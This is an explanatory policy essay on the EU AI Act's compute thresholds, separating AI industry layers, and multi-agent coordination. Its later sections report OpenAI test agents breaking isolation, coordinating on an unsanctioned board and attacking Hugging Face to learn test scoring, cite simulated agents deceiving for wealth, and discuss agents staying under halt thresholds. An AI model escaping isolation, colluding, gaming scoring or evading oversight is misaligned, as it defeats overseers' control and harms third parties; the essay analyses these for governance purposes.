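|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, then train it further with 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> and give it a new name | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
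| Train two models with 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> each and merge their parameters | 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
| Spend 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> generating private training text, then 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> on training | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Yes |
| Do the same, but publish all the generated text | 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |
| Spend 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> training a small model to imitate one that took 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | No |

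The first arrangement fails because the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the first large training run as part of the same model. In the third, even generated text that the developer throws away counts. The fourth escapes because published text is hard to tell apart from other public data.

The last arrangement is called distillation, and the computation used to produce the larger model need not count towards the smaller model's total. This is a substantial gap, since the small model can gain abilities that took far more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to create. The gap may be narrower for a developer that distils its own model, because the Commission takes a broad view of what belongs to a single model and mentions distillation as one reason the boundaries are hard to draw. In both cases, the main safeguard is the Commission's power to designate models by their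 capabilities.

The count is also approximate. The Commission accepts a provider's best estimate if it is accurate to within 30%, so a company that honestly reports 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations may have used as many as 1.17 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

The one-third threshold has a different weakness. Suppose one firm modifies the model that took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, using 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> of its own, and a second firm then modifies the result using another 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Together they have used 60% as much computation as the original training, but each has stayed below a third. The guidelines have no rule for adding up the work of independent firms. If the original company had commissioned the work, all of it would count as that company's own development.

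The Commission could still find that one of the firms had changed the model significantly, because the fraction is only an indication. It would also need to rely on this wider test for small changes, such as retraining a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which might use very little computation.

A modifier may not know its threshold, because the Annex XII list does not include the number of operations used in training. If the firm can neither learn nor estimate that number, the European Commission sets the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>. In the example, the firm would reach this threshold with a third of the computation it could otherwise have used.

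### Agents assembled from several firms' parts

AI agents make it harder to tell who has changed a system's purpose. Suppose a hospital gives its staff a general-purpose agent from one company. The agent can use a scheduling program from a second company and a laboratory service from a third. A manager asks it to reduce waiting times. The agent detects that some patients' results take longer than others' and starts reordering the queue in the emergency department. It is now doing triage, although none of the companies sold its product for that purpose and the hospital never decided to use the agent that way.

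Schnurr thinks Article 25 is poorly suited to such a case, because it depends on somebody having modified the purpose. He also warns against making the test too easy to meet. If every employer whose staff use a general assistant for a sensitive task became a provider, thousands of organisations would need conformity assessments for software they had barely altered.

Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, offer a general theory of where responsibility ends up when agents combine services from several firms. They distinguish the interface boundary, where users start tasks and the agent passes work along, from the accountability boundary, where somebody keeps the evidence, reviews the result, approves it and answers for it. Agents make it easy to move the interface boundary, but the accountability boundary may stay where it was.

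Whether work moves to an outside supplier depends on how hard the output is to check and whether responsibility for it can pass to someone else. Extracting a date of birth from a form is easy to check, so a hospital can buy a separate component to do it. A decision about which patient can safely wait is hard to check, and the hospital cannot easily pass the blame to a supplier. Hydari and Muzaffar would expect one organisation to keep both the evidence and the approval for such a decision, even if it obtained some of the work from outside.

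They also describe "rule debt", which builds up when an organisation's rules move from managed software into instructions for an agent. A nurse might tell the agent to move anyone over 75 with chest pain to the front of the queue. The rule may be sensible, but it has no owner, version history or test record, and the hospital remains responsible for its effects.

This theory supports making one integrator responsible for the whole system. The Act already does so when a firm sells a finished high-risk system, since that firm must assess everything inside it. A patient's family or an inspector then knows whom to ask. But an integrator can answer for a component only if it can find out how the component behaves. A small software firm has little power to make a large model company reveal more than Annex XII lists, and a hospital usually has less. Hydari and Muzaffar illustrate their theory with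 examples but do not test it, and they use it to explain how organisations will behave, not to propose how to apply the Act.

A workable compromise would require the integrator to assess the combination and suppliers to answer the integrator's questions. The written agreements under Article 25 nearly do this when a firm sells a high-risk system. They do not help much when a hospital connects four approved systems or an agent chooses its own tools, because it is then unclear whether anyone is the provider of the whole.

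### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties of model companies have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that put a model on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

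The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August. He reports that the office also opened a reporting channel for firms that build on others' models, which the software firm in the example could use to complain about poor documentation. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security and outside evaluations, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

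On 11 September, after incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their limits, a European Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. The Commission is also building secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This would let it rely less on what developers choose to report. In October, it was still reviewing companies' replies to its requests, and Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that a request does not establish that a company broke the law.

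Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, although the spokesman also said that the Act was "fully enforced". The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For more than a year, regulators can use the Act to examine the model behind a triage tool but cannot enforce the Act's high-risk requirements for the tool itself. Existing medical device law may fill part of this gap.

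### What the division saves

Dividing the duties could save a lot of work. Suppose that 1,000 firms build products on one model, and that it takes ten staff-years to evaluate the model thoroughly and one to evaluate each product. If every firm had to evaluate both, the total would be 11,000 staff-years. If the model company evaluated the model once and the firms relied on its results, the total would be 1,010. Even if poor documentation forced each firm to spend another staff-year repeating some of the model tests, the total would be 2,010.

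This is a good reason to keep the division, even with its gaps. Requiring every product to be tested from scratch would mostly exclude small firms, many of which could not carry out the tests well. But the calculation leaves out the cost of testing approved products together, which the hospital with four systems needed. Somebody has to do that testing, and its cost will reduce the saving.

Some of the gaps would be easy to narrow. According to Schnurr, the Act does not appear to require a firm that modifies a system to tell the original provider. If firms had to notify both suppliers and known users of important changes, the makers of system C would have learned that A's scores had shifted. Schnurr also suggests periodic reviews of whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, though he notes that these reviews would raise compliance costs. The AI Office could add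 the sharing of evaluation results to its voluntary contract templates, so that small firms would not have to negotiate for them individually.

A company that builds a product on its own model avoids many of these problems because it already has the test results, training records and trade secrets. The Act permits this and gives the company both sets of duties. The Act's gaps therefore give customers a reason to buy the model and the product from the same company. That may make responsibility clearer, but it also puts more of the system under one party's control, and only limits on ownership would prevent this.

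## Separate owners for chips, cloud, models and applications

The American law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) have proposed limits of this kind. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. When somebody asks ChatGPT a question, for example, the application passes it to an OpenAI model, which runs in a Microsoft data centre on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made.

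| Layer | Who controlled it when they wrote | Duty they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia in design, TSMC in manufacture | Serve customers equally while chips are scarce |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Accept all customers at uniform, published prices |
| Models | The few firms that could afford to train the largest ones | Give application developers equal access |
| Applications | Many firms, most of them dependent on the layers below | None of this kind |

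Narechania and Sitaraman's clearest proposal for ownership is to ban cloud companies from also owning the layers above the cloud, models and applications. A cloud company that also sells models has a motive to give its own models the scarcest chips or the lowest prices. Without models of its own, it would have less reason to favour one developer over another. It could still overcharge customers or turn them away, so they would combine the ban with equal-access rules.

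They would allow chips and cloud to stay under one owner if that improves the service. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, has also discussed splitting these layers, for instance by separating cloud businesses from chip design.

These proposals are mainly about market power. *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a shorter policy brief by Sitaraman and Narechania, lists high prices, copied products and customers who cannot easily switch suppliers, along with risks to national security, equality and democracy. The proposals address safety mostly through licences for certain models and a duty on cloud companies to know their customers, as banks must. A government could adopt both measures without changing ownership.

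### Why a ban may be easier to police

Suppose a cloud company makes an outside developer wait six hours for chips while its own developers wait one. A regulator enforcing equal treatment would have to obtain the records of both queues and decide whether the jobs were comparable. The company might blame a broken machine or a difference between contracts. The outside developer might never learn that the company's own developers had waited less. If the law instead banned a company from owning both a cloud business and a developer, the regulator would only have to find out who owned them.

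Lina Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, made this argument about large internet companies in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019). She traces it to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone networks. Around 1970, the FCC worried that telephone companies would favour their own computing businesses in ways that were "numerous and difficult to detect", and doubted that it would act promptly even on the abuses it discovered.

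Rules of conduct also require a company to act continually against its own interests. When Google bought the flight-search company ITA, the Justice Department made it set up internal barriers against misusing information about rivals that relied on ITA's software. Khan notes that the public does not know whether the barriers worked. A year after the requirement expired, Google shut down the service that had given outsiders access to the software.

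But companies can also get around a ban on ownership. In 1906, Congress barred railroads from carrying goods they had a stake in, but the Supreme Court then ruled that the ban did not cover every company in which a railroad held shares. A 1956 law separated banking from commerce but covered only firms that owned more than one bank. By 1970, each of the six largest American banks had formed a holding company that owned only one bank and so was free to enter other businesses. Congress then extended the law to cover these holding companies.

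Khan accepts that a bright-line ban will block some harmless arrangements and miss some harmful ones. The ban's main advantage is that evasion tends to be visible. Congress could see the new bank holding companies and respond to them, but a regulator may never find out that a company has favoured its own developers in a queue.

### How the Bell System was opened and divided

The US government tried conduct rules, then separate subsidiaries, then a full break-up to regulate the telephone industry. Until 1984, AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, provided most local and long-distance service. They also made telephones and ran Bell Labs, a leading research laboratory.

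AT&T long forbade customers to attach other companies' equipment to its lines, arguing that faulty devices could damage the network. The FCC rejected this blanket ban in 1968. AT&T then required customers to rent a protective device from it before connecting such equipment. In the late 1970s, the FCC replaced this requirement with technical standards, including limits on the voltage that equipment could send into a line. Manufacturers could register designs that met the standards, and customers could plug the equipment into an ordinary socket.

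This interface rule served both competition and safety. It worked because engineers could list the electrical harms a telephone might do to the network and test for each one. Nobody has a comparably complete list of the harms an application might do with a model's answers.

The FCC chose partial separation for data processing. From 1971, it let larger telephone companies enter the business only through a subsidiary with its own name, accounts, officers, staff and equipment. A court settlement had already barred the Bell System from the business.

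The boundary between carrying data and processing it soon caused disputes because some services did both. In 1980, the FCC drew a new line between "basic" transmission and "enhanced" services such as email, and required only AT&T and its smaller rival GTE to use separate subsidiaries. Six years later, it decided that separation had hurt the public too much by reducing efficiency and innovation, and replaced the requirement with equal-access rules. A federal court twice found that the FCC had not properly justified the change. A regulator separating models from applications would face similar disputes, since a chatbot that searches the web and edits files could belong to either layer.

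The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, alleging among other things that the company refused to connect rivals to its local networks and gave them inferior maintenance. The department wanted a complete break between AT&T and its local telephone companies. Under a settlement that took effect in 1984, AT&T gave up those companies, which had to offer every long-distance carrier access "equal in type, quality, and price" to AT&T's. The settlement also barred the local companies from certain other businesses, and a judge supervised it for twelve years.

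In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (2022), the economists Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer compared American patents in telecommunications with patents in other technologies, before and after the break-up. Telecommunications patents rose by about a fifth relative to the others, and companies unconnected with Bell accounted for the increase. The comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends without the break-up, which is hard to confirm because telephone networks were also becoming digital. Patents are also only a rough measure of invention. Still, the result is evidence that dividing a company with a great laboratory need not reduce invention in its field.

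Khan offers cruder evidence from television. In 1970, the FCC barred the three big networks from taking a financial interest in independent producers' programmes. By 1990, the number of independent stations had risen from 65 to 340, and the networks' share of the evening audience had fallen from 90% to 62%. Cable television and video recorders spread over the same period, so the rule cannot account for all of that change.

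### Paid by the minute

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 replaced the settlement with rules to promote competition. Local companies had to let new rivals connect to their networks and lease parts of them. When a customer of one company called a customer of another, the caller's company paid the other for completing the call. This was fair as long as calls went both ways in similar numbers.

Some new companies therefore signed up internet service providers, which received long calls from people's modems and made almost none. Suppose a household is online for two hours a day and its telephone company pays the provider's telephone company half a cent a minute (both figures are invented). In a 30-day month, the household's company pays 3,600 × $0.005 = $18, perhaps nearly as much as the household pays for its line.

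In a 2001 order, the FCC found that the new companies received on average eighteen times as much traffic as they sent. They were billing about $2 billion a year, 90% of it for calls to internet providers. The FCC concluded that the payments had distorted the market, so it cut the rates sharply. Like the electricity traders in California, these companies had found a payment rule that rewarded an unusual pattern of traffic, although their calls were real and the customers wanted them.

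A similar rule for AI could have the same weakness. For example, if a law made model companies pay an outside checking service for each request they sent it, the service would profit from designs that generated unnecessary requests.

The parts of the Bell System also began to rejoin. In 2005, SBC, one of the former local companies, bought AT&T and took its name. Verizon, another descendant of the local companies, bought the long-distance carrier MCI soon afterwards. Khan cites a study according to which the government's approval of these mergers ended the competition that the 1996 Act was meant to create. Mobile and cable companies now offered other ways to make a call, so the old monopoly did not fully return. But local and long-distance service had stayed separate only as long as the government chose to keep them apart.

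### What separation might cost

A company that designs chips, runs data centres and trains models can save money by fitting each to the others. It may lose some of these savings, which economists call economies of scope, if it has to contract with outsiders instead. Economies of scope were one reason the FCC stopped requiring separate subsidiaries in 1986.

Separation could also reduce funding for advanced research. Large technology companies can pay for training with profits from older businesses, much as telephone charges supported Bell Labs. Khan considers this kind of funding dangerous when a dominant company uses it to take over new markets. But without a parent company to provide it, a model developer may be unable to pay for its next training run.

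The effect would depend on how the law treated partial ownership. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) lists Microsoft's investment of up to $5 billion in the model developer Anthropic. If the law banned only full ownership, Microsoft could still gain influence through such stakes. If it banned all investment across layers, developers would lose one of their main sources of money.

Even a strict ban on owning more than one layer would not stop concentration within a layer. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models an industry in which better models attract more users, whose feedback improves the models further. When companies learn from this feedback faster than the data goes out of date, a small lead can grow until one company takes most of the market, even without mergers or unfair conduct.

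Zhang and Zhang also describe a "wrapper trap", in which a general model becomes able to do what an application was built to do. A firm that sells software for summarising contracts may lose its customers once the underlying model can summarise them well by itself. Work would then move from the application layer to the model layer without any company buying another. To prevent this, a regulator would have to limit what models could do directly for users, which would be far more intrusive than a rule on ownership.

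### A model that favours rules of conduct

Besanson, an economist in Buenos Aires, recommends separation only as a last resort. His model has one company that sells access to an AI model and also sells its own application. The company can give rival applications slower or less reliable service. This wins customers for its own application, but it may drive away rivals that pay for access. The gap between the quality it gives itself and the quality it gives each rival is

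[αms<sub>U</sub>(1 − s<sub>U</sub> + s) − pρη/q] / γ.

Here α is the importance of service quality to an application, m is the company's profit margin on its own application, s<sub>U</sub> is that application's market share, and s is the market share of each rival. The access fee is p, q is the quality that rivals receive, ρ is the chance that a rival enters the market, η is how strongly that chance responds to quality, and γ is a cost factor.

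Suppose, with invented figures, that α = 0.6, m = 1.67, s<sub>U</sub> = 0.4 and s = 0.1. The first term, which is the company's gain from favouring itself, is then 0.28. If the second term, which is the fees at risk, is 0.20 and γ is 0.4, the quality gap is 0.08 / 0.4 = 0.2. On the model's scale from 0 to 1, the company's own application might receive a quality of 0.6 and each rival 0.4. If the access fee doubled and nothing else changed except the quality given to rivals, the gap would almost disappear, because each rival would be worth more as a customer.

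The result depends on several assumptions:

- There is only one supplier of AI models.
- All rival applications are alike.
- Customers weigh quality against price, with random differences in taste (a "logit" model of demand).
- Each rival pays a flat fee for access.

Besanson acknowledges that business customers in 2026 could choose among three major suppliers, and that software for switching between models weakens the motive to discriminate. The flat fee may also exaggerate that motive, because real suppliers usually charge by use and so earn more when a rival application succeeds.

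He proposes that suppliers give rivals nearly the same quality of service as they give their own applications, explain how their assistants choose among services, offer access on fair terms, and disclose who can use their most advanced models. An auditor could check the first duty by sending identical requests through the rivals' connection and the supplier's own, then comparing the delays.

He objects that separation would destroy economies of scope, but his formula cannot show how large that loss would be, because it is derived from a case in which the model sets those economies to zero. His preference for conduct rules is reasonable if auditors can easily detect poor service. Khan's argument is stronger where they cannot, as when a supplier tells its own application team about a new feature months before it tells anyone else.

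### Deals between layers in 2026

The industry has been moving towards more integration. In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, a site where developers share and download models, for $12.93 billion. It also promised to leave the site open, according to The Next Web's report, *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open*. The deal joins the leading designer of AI chips to a main distribution point for models. Separating only the cloud from the layers above it might not prevent such a deal, because Nvidia's main business is chips.

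SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought Cursor, a popular application for writing software. Cursor had relied partly on models from OpenAI, which has a competing tool. On 28 August, OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access and proposed 12 November as the date.

A law separating models from applications would have blocked SpaceX's purchase and required OpenAI to give up its own tool. An equal-access rule would have allowed the purchase but made OpenAI justify cutting Cursor off. OpenAI might be able to justify this, since a rival model company that owns an application can see the answers OpenAI's models send to it and might train its own model on them. A regulator would have to decide whether a narrower remedy, such as a ban on that training, would be enough.

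Besanson reports that in March 2026 Microsoft began offering Anthropic's Claude in its office software alongside OpenAI's models. He thinks competition and regulatory attention both contributed to the decision. But Microsoft still chooses which models its customers can use, and it could reverse the decision without anyone's permission.

### More owners, or more firms to watch?

Suppose three companies each own all four layers. If a law splits each company into four, a safety regulator has twelve firms to supervise instead of three. If every firm sells to all three firms in the next layer, there are nine trading relationships at each of the three boundaries, or 27 in all. The smaller firms may have fewer safety staff than the original companies had, and the regulator will need to combine information that one company used to hold. The EU AI Act's documentation duties already leave information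 gaps of this kind.

Separate ownership can also give regulators more evidence. When a company trains a model in its own data centres, outsiders may see no record of how much computing it used. An independent cloud company would bill the developer for that computing, and a regulator could compare the bill with the developer's account of its training. The two firms would also have less reason to protect each other than two divisions of one company would.

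The cloud company would have limited evidence, since a bill shows how many chips a customer used and for how long, but not what the model learned. It might also be reluctant to report a customer that brought in much of its revenue. If it cut off a developer it thought was dangerous, the developer could move its model to another cloud company. Separate ownership of the layers therefore gives the cloud company only a weak veto, unless all cloud companies have to follow the same rule.

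Equal-access duties could weaken the veto further. A cloud company that had to accept every customer could not turn away a developer whose security looked poor. The law would need a safety exception, but a company could then use safety as an excuse to exclude a competitor. Besanson discusses this problem in connection with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 only to selected partners. He thinks such restrictions can be legitimate, but he would require companies to disclose their conditions for access so that authorities can distinguish real precautions from attempts to shut out rivals.

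Competition and safety also conflict over the number of firms in each layer. Competition authorities would like many cloud companies, but a safety regulator could more easily require identity checks and training records from three than from three hundred. Narechania and Sitaraman's proposed ban on cloud companies owning models would help both, because it would remove these companies' stake in particular models without immediately adding more of them to supervise. Their proposals for easier switching and a publicly owned cloud might later increase the number of cloud companies.

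The safety case for separating models from applications is weaker. The developer would still have the whole model, and no outside application company could stop it from running the model for its own purposes. Application companies might notice dangerous answers and report them, but they can do that now. Separation would make them more independent of the developer, but it would also add another boundary where each side might assume that the other had done the testing.

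## AI agents with different owners acting together

Even if every layer of the AI industry had a different owner, the owners' AI agents could work together. Two open standards make this easier by giving agents a common way to find and use what other firms offer.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024, connects AI applications to tools, data and services (Agentic AI Foundation, *MCP Is Growing Up*, 2026). Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents to each other. An agent might use MCP to search a company's database, then use A2A to hand a job to another firm's agent and wait for the result.

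*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which four agents prepare a financial report that none of them could produce alone. Agent A divides up the work. Agent B searches for market news and company filings, agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results.

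Suppose each agent belongs to a different firm. A2A standardises four things, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, and A and B would use them roughly as follows:

1. A reads B's agent card, a file that states what B can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
2. A sends B a task, which has an identification number and a record of its progress.
3. The agents exchange messages, which may contain text, files or structured data.
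4. B returns an artifact, the product of the task. Here it is the set of filings.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists among its goals letting one agent work with another without seeing the other's tools, memory, model or plan. This lets a firm rent out an agent without revealing trade secrets, but it also means that nobody can see the whole job.

| Party | What it can see | What it cannot see |
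|---|---|---|
| Owner of A | Every task A assigned and every result | How B, C and D did the work, or which other agents they used |
| Owner of C | The filings it received and the figures it returned | What the figures are for |
| Regulator | Whatever a firm hands over | Everything else |

A common format would help a regulator who had already obtained the firms' records, because a task should have the same number in each firm's records. But this depends on someone keeping those records, and WorkOS, which sells login software to businesses, lists the lack of standardised audit trails among the gaps in the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

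### General ability in a network of narrower agents

Tomašev and his co-authors, all at Google DeepMind, think artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network like this. They define AGI as AI that can perform any task people routinely perform. Under their patchwork AGI hypothesis, the agents in the network would collectively have the necessary skills, though no single agent would have them all.

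The argument is mostly economic. The most advanced model costs more than many tasks are worth, so firms buy cheaper agents that do one job well enough, along with software that sends each task to a suitable agent. Standards such as MCP and A2A reduce the cost of connecting agents. The network will remain sparse if these connections stay expensive, but if they become almost free, it may grow faster than the measures meant to make it safe.

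The change could be gradual or sudden. A better program for assigning tasks might combine skills already scattered across the network, and agents might also find and hire each other without a central program. People could fill the remaining gaps, such as physical work. Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if the agents set the objectives and coordinated the work.

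They do not test the hypothesis, and the evidence on combining models is mixed. Feng and colleagues found that combined models solved some problems that none of the models could solve alone, but Tran and Kiela found that teams of agents rarely beat a single agent on reasoning questions when both used the same amount of computation. A team should do better when its members have different tools or data. A single model might also become general before a network of agents does, but several such models could then form a network that raises many of the same problems.

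A single model takes a set of tests, and its developer can announce the results. A network has no obvious moment of arrival, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest several signs to watch for:

- Groups of agents routinely solve tasks that none of their members can solve alone, across a wide range of subjects.
- The hardest tasks that the best groups can complete become harder.
- New combinations of agents produce new kinds of ability more often.
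- Some agents settle into a stable group that exchanges large amounts of data, which the paper calls an "intelligence core".

These signs are hard to measure from outside because an observer would need to know which agents deal with each other and what each can do alone. Owners can also copy, delete and restart agents, so even a complete record would soon be out of date.

### Why a limit on each agent may not limit the group

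A regulator might try to prevent dangerous abilities by testing each agent separately. Suppose, with invented figures, that a dangerous task has four steps and the law bans any agent that can complete all four more than 1% of the time. Four agents each specialise in a different step. Each succeeds at its own step 95% of the time and at any other step 10% of the time. Working alone, an agent completes the task with probability

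0.95 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.1%,

so all four are legal. If each does only its own step, the group succeeds with probability

0.95<sup>4</sup> ≈ 81%.

Even if each of the three handovers fails 3% of the time, the group still succeeds about 74% of the time.

The regulator could lower the limit, but it would have to ban agents for being good at a single step, which may be as ordinary as reading documents. People or agents can spread harmful work across systems that each look harmless. Approving the parts separately therefore fails here for much the same reason that McCullough's two secure computers leaked once he connected them.

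The EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations has a similar gap because it applies to one model at a time. Letting finished models exchange messages involves no training, so it adds nothing to any model's total.

### Higher petrol margins without an agreement

Programs with different owners can affect each other without exchanging messages. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied this at German petrol stations, where AI pricing software became widely available in 2017. It measured the software's effect on stations' margins, the difference between what they charge for fuel and what they pay for it.

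Nobody had published a list of the stations that used the software, so the researchers had to infer it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), an earlier summary of the same study, explains that they looked for abrupt changes in four kinds of behaviour: how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as a user if its largest changes in at least two of these fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations had such changes, mostly around mid-2017.

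Margins at the stations that adopted the software might have risen anyway, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a sign that the brand's headquarters was supporting adoption, for example by paying part of the cost. This method isolates the software's effect if headquarters did not base its support on conditions at the particular station.

Using the software raised margins by roughly 15% on average, but not at stations without local competitors. In places with only two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and were then almost 40% higher than in similar places where no station had. If the original margin was 8 cents a litre, for instance, drivers would pay about 3 cents a litre more.

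Clark and Ershov report that where all the stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. Fast matching can keep prices high because it leaves a station little time to profit from a cut. In an invented example, two stations each sell 500 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre, so each earns €50 an hour. One cuts its price by 2 cents and takes 300 litres an hour from the other, which raises its own earnings to €64. Once the rival matches the cut, each sells 500 litres an hour at a margin of 8 cents and earns €40.

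| When the rival matches | Effect on the first station over a 10-hour day |
|---|---|
| After 5 hours | 5 × €14 − 5 × €10 = €20 gain |
| After 6 minutes | 0.1 × €14 − 9.9 × €10 ≈ €98 loss |

When rivals respond this quickly, a station has no reason to cut its price, even if the owners have never spoken.

The study shows what happened in a real market, but it does not establish that anyone intended to collude. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by the software firms or the petrol brands. According to the developers, most customers let the software set prices without human intervention. Simulations have shown that pricing programs can learn by trial and error to keep prices high and punish price cuts, but other theoretical work found that some combinations of programs can increase competition.

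The researchers also could not tell whether competing stations used the same software. If they did, its supplier might have acted as a hub that collected data from all of them. American plaintiffs made a similar claim about rents in more than 20 lawsuits against the software company RealPage in 2022 and 2023. A regulator could investigate a shared supplier, but it might find no communication at all if the stations used different programs. As of 2023, adopting pricing software independently did not break competition law in most countries.

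Germany had made this easier for the software by requiring stations to disclose their prices. When a rule makes public what passes through an interface, the participants can also use that information to monitor each other.

### Deception in a simulation, coordination at OpenAI

The petrol study concerns pricing software. For agents built on language models, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) cites a 2025 simulation of an economy called La Serenissima. During crises, 31.4% of the agents behaved deceptively, and they accumulated wealth 234% faster than the honest ones. The simulation did not explicitly reward deception, although gaining wealth may have served as a reward. It provides little evidence that the deception was intentional, and none about how often deployed agents deceive each other.

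Ruan also cites *Agents of Chaos*, in which twenty researchers spent two weeks attacking live agents and described sixteen cases. The failures arose when language models had lasting memory, tools and authority to act for someone. Because the researchers were trying to cause failures, the cases show what can go wrong but not how often it does. Ruan's working paper has not been peer-reviewed, and Ruan's foundation promotes its own blockchain and token as the remedy.

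More direct evidence of coordination came in July 2026, when OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

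The agents divided up the work, and one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some risked their own tasks in experiments to gain information for the others. METR concluded that the agents had together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone.

Unlike the petrol researchers, METR could read the agents' written reasoning. Agents joined the attack even though they had recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. The attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the tests were scored. The agents' reasoning is closer to evidence of intent than a pattern of prices is, although it may not reveal everything that shapes their behaviour.

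The incident is weaker evidence about products in ordinary use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were running under reduced safeguards and that a research model OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

A single company also ran all the agents, so the incident tested isolation rather than separate ownership. Many of the agents had similar objectives, which Drexler lists among the conditions that make collusion easier. Agents from rival firms might cooperate less, but if they did cooperate, no single firm could stop them all or read all their records.

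### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence in a market where agents trade services under fixed rules, because they do not expect any single measure to control a network of agents.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Shape how agents deal with one another | Controlled links to the outside world, permanent records, automatic halts |
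| Baseline agent safety | Keep out unreliable agents | Resistance to attack, a dependable way to stop each agent |
| Monitoring | Catch new or unexpected behaviour | Maps of who deals with whom, human overseers who can intervene |
| Regulation | Add authority from outside the market | Liability, insurance, limits on how much power one group can gather |

Several of the market rules resemble those in finance. An agent's owner might pay a deposit before the agent accepted a high-stakes task, and lose the deposit if an independent overseer confirmed misconduct. A sudden rise in transactions could trigger higher fees for the busiest agents and, in an emergency, a halt to all non-essential activity. An agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay for making searches worse for everyone else.

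The proposal has several difficulties, most of which the paper acknowledges. Agents are useful because they affect the outside world, but any channel they use to do this is also a possible escape route. Human overseers can approve important actions, but agents may send more requests than the overseers can check. Safety measures also cost money, so the owner of an unsafe agent can charge less. A certificate may help buyers identify safer agents, provided the certifier can measure the risk.

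An agent that knows what level of activity triggers a halt might stay just below it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend triggers that change and that participants cannot see, much as a financial auditor does not announce which accounts it will check. This would make evasion harder, but it would also make it difficult for an honest firm to know why the overseer had stopped its agents, or to challenge the decision.

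The paper suggests that a network of agents might be easier to govern than one very capable system, because a regulator can observe dealings between agents more easily than the inner workings of a model. This is plausible as long as the agents use the channels that the regulator watches, but agents at OpenAI found another one. The German stations didn't need a private channel, because their prices were public.

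Tomašev and colleagues also assume somebody can make agents stay inside the market. But MCP and A2A connect agents wherever their owners choose to run them. Their framework is for a larger future network, and many of its measures do not yet exist in working form.

### Identifying agents and keeping their records

An overseer first needs to know whose agent did what. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each agent an unforgeable digital identity tied to a verified legal owner. Agents created by other agents would also need a link to an owner. If ten apparently independent agents voted on a plan, an overseer could discover that one company owned all ten.

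MCP's maintainers are working on part of this. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) announced plans for the next release on 22 August, and WorkOS reports that agent identity is one of five priorities. The protocol already requires software to check which service issued a login credential. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, this prevents attacks that rely on confusing one service with another.

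Identifying an agent's owner establishes who is responsible for the agent, but not what it will do. Everyone knew who owned the German petrol stations, for example, but that did not show how their pricing software would behave. An owner's name also does not show whether competitors rent the same model, which would make their agents likely to make the same mistakes.

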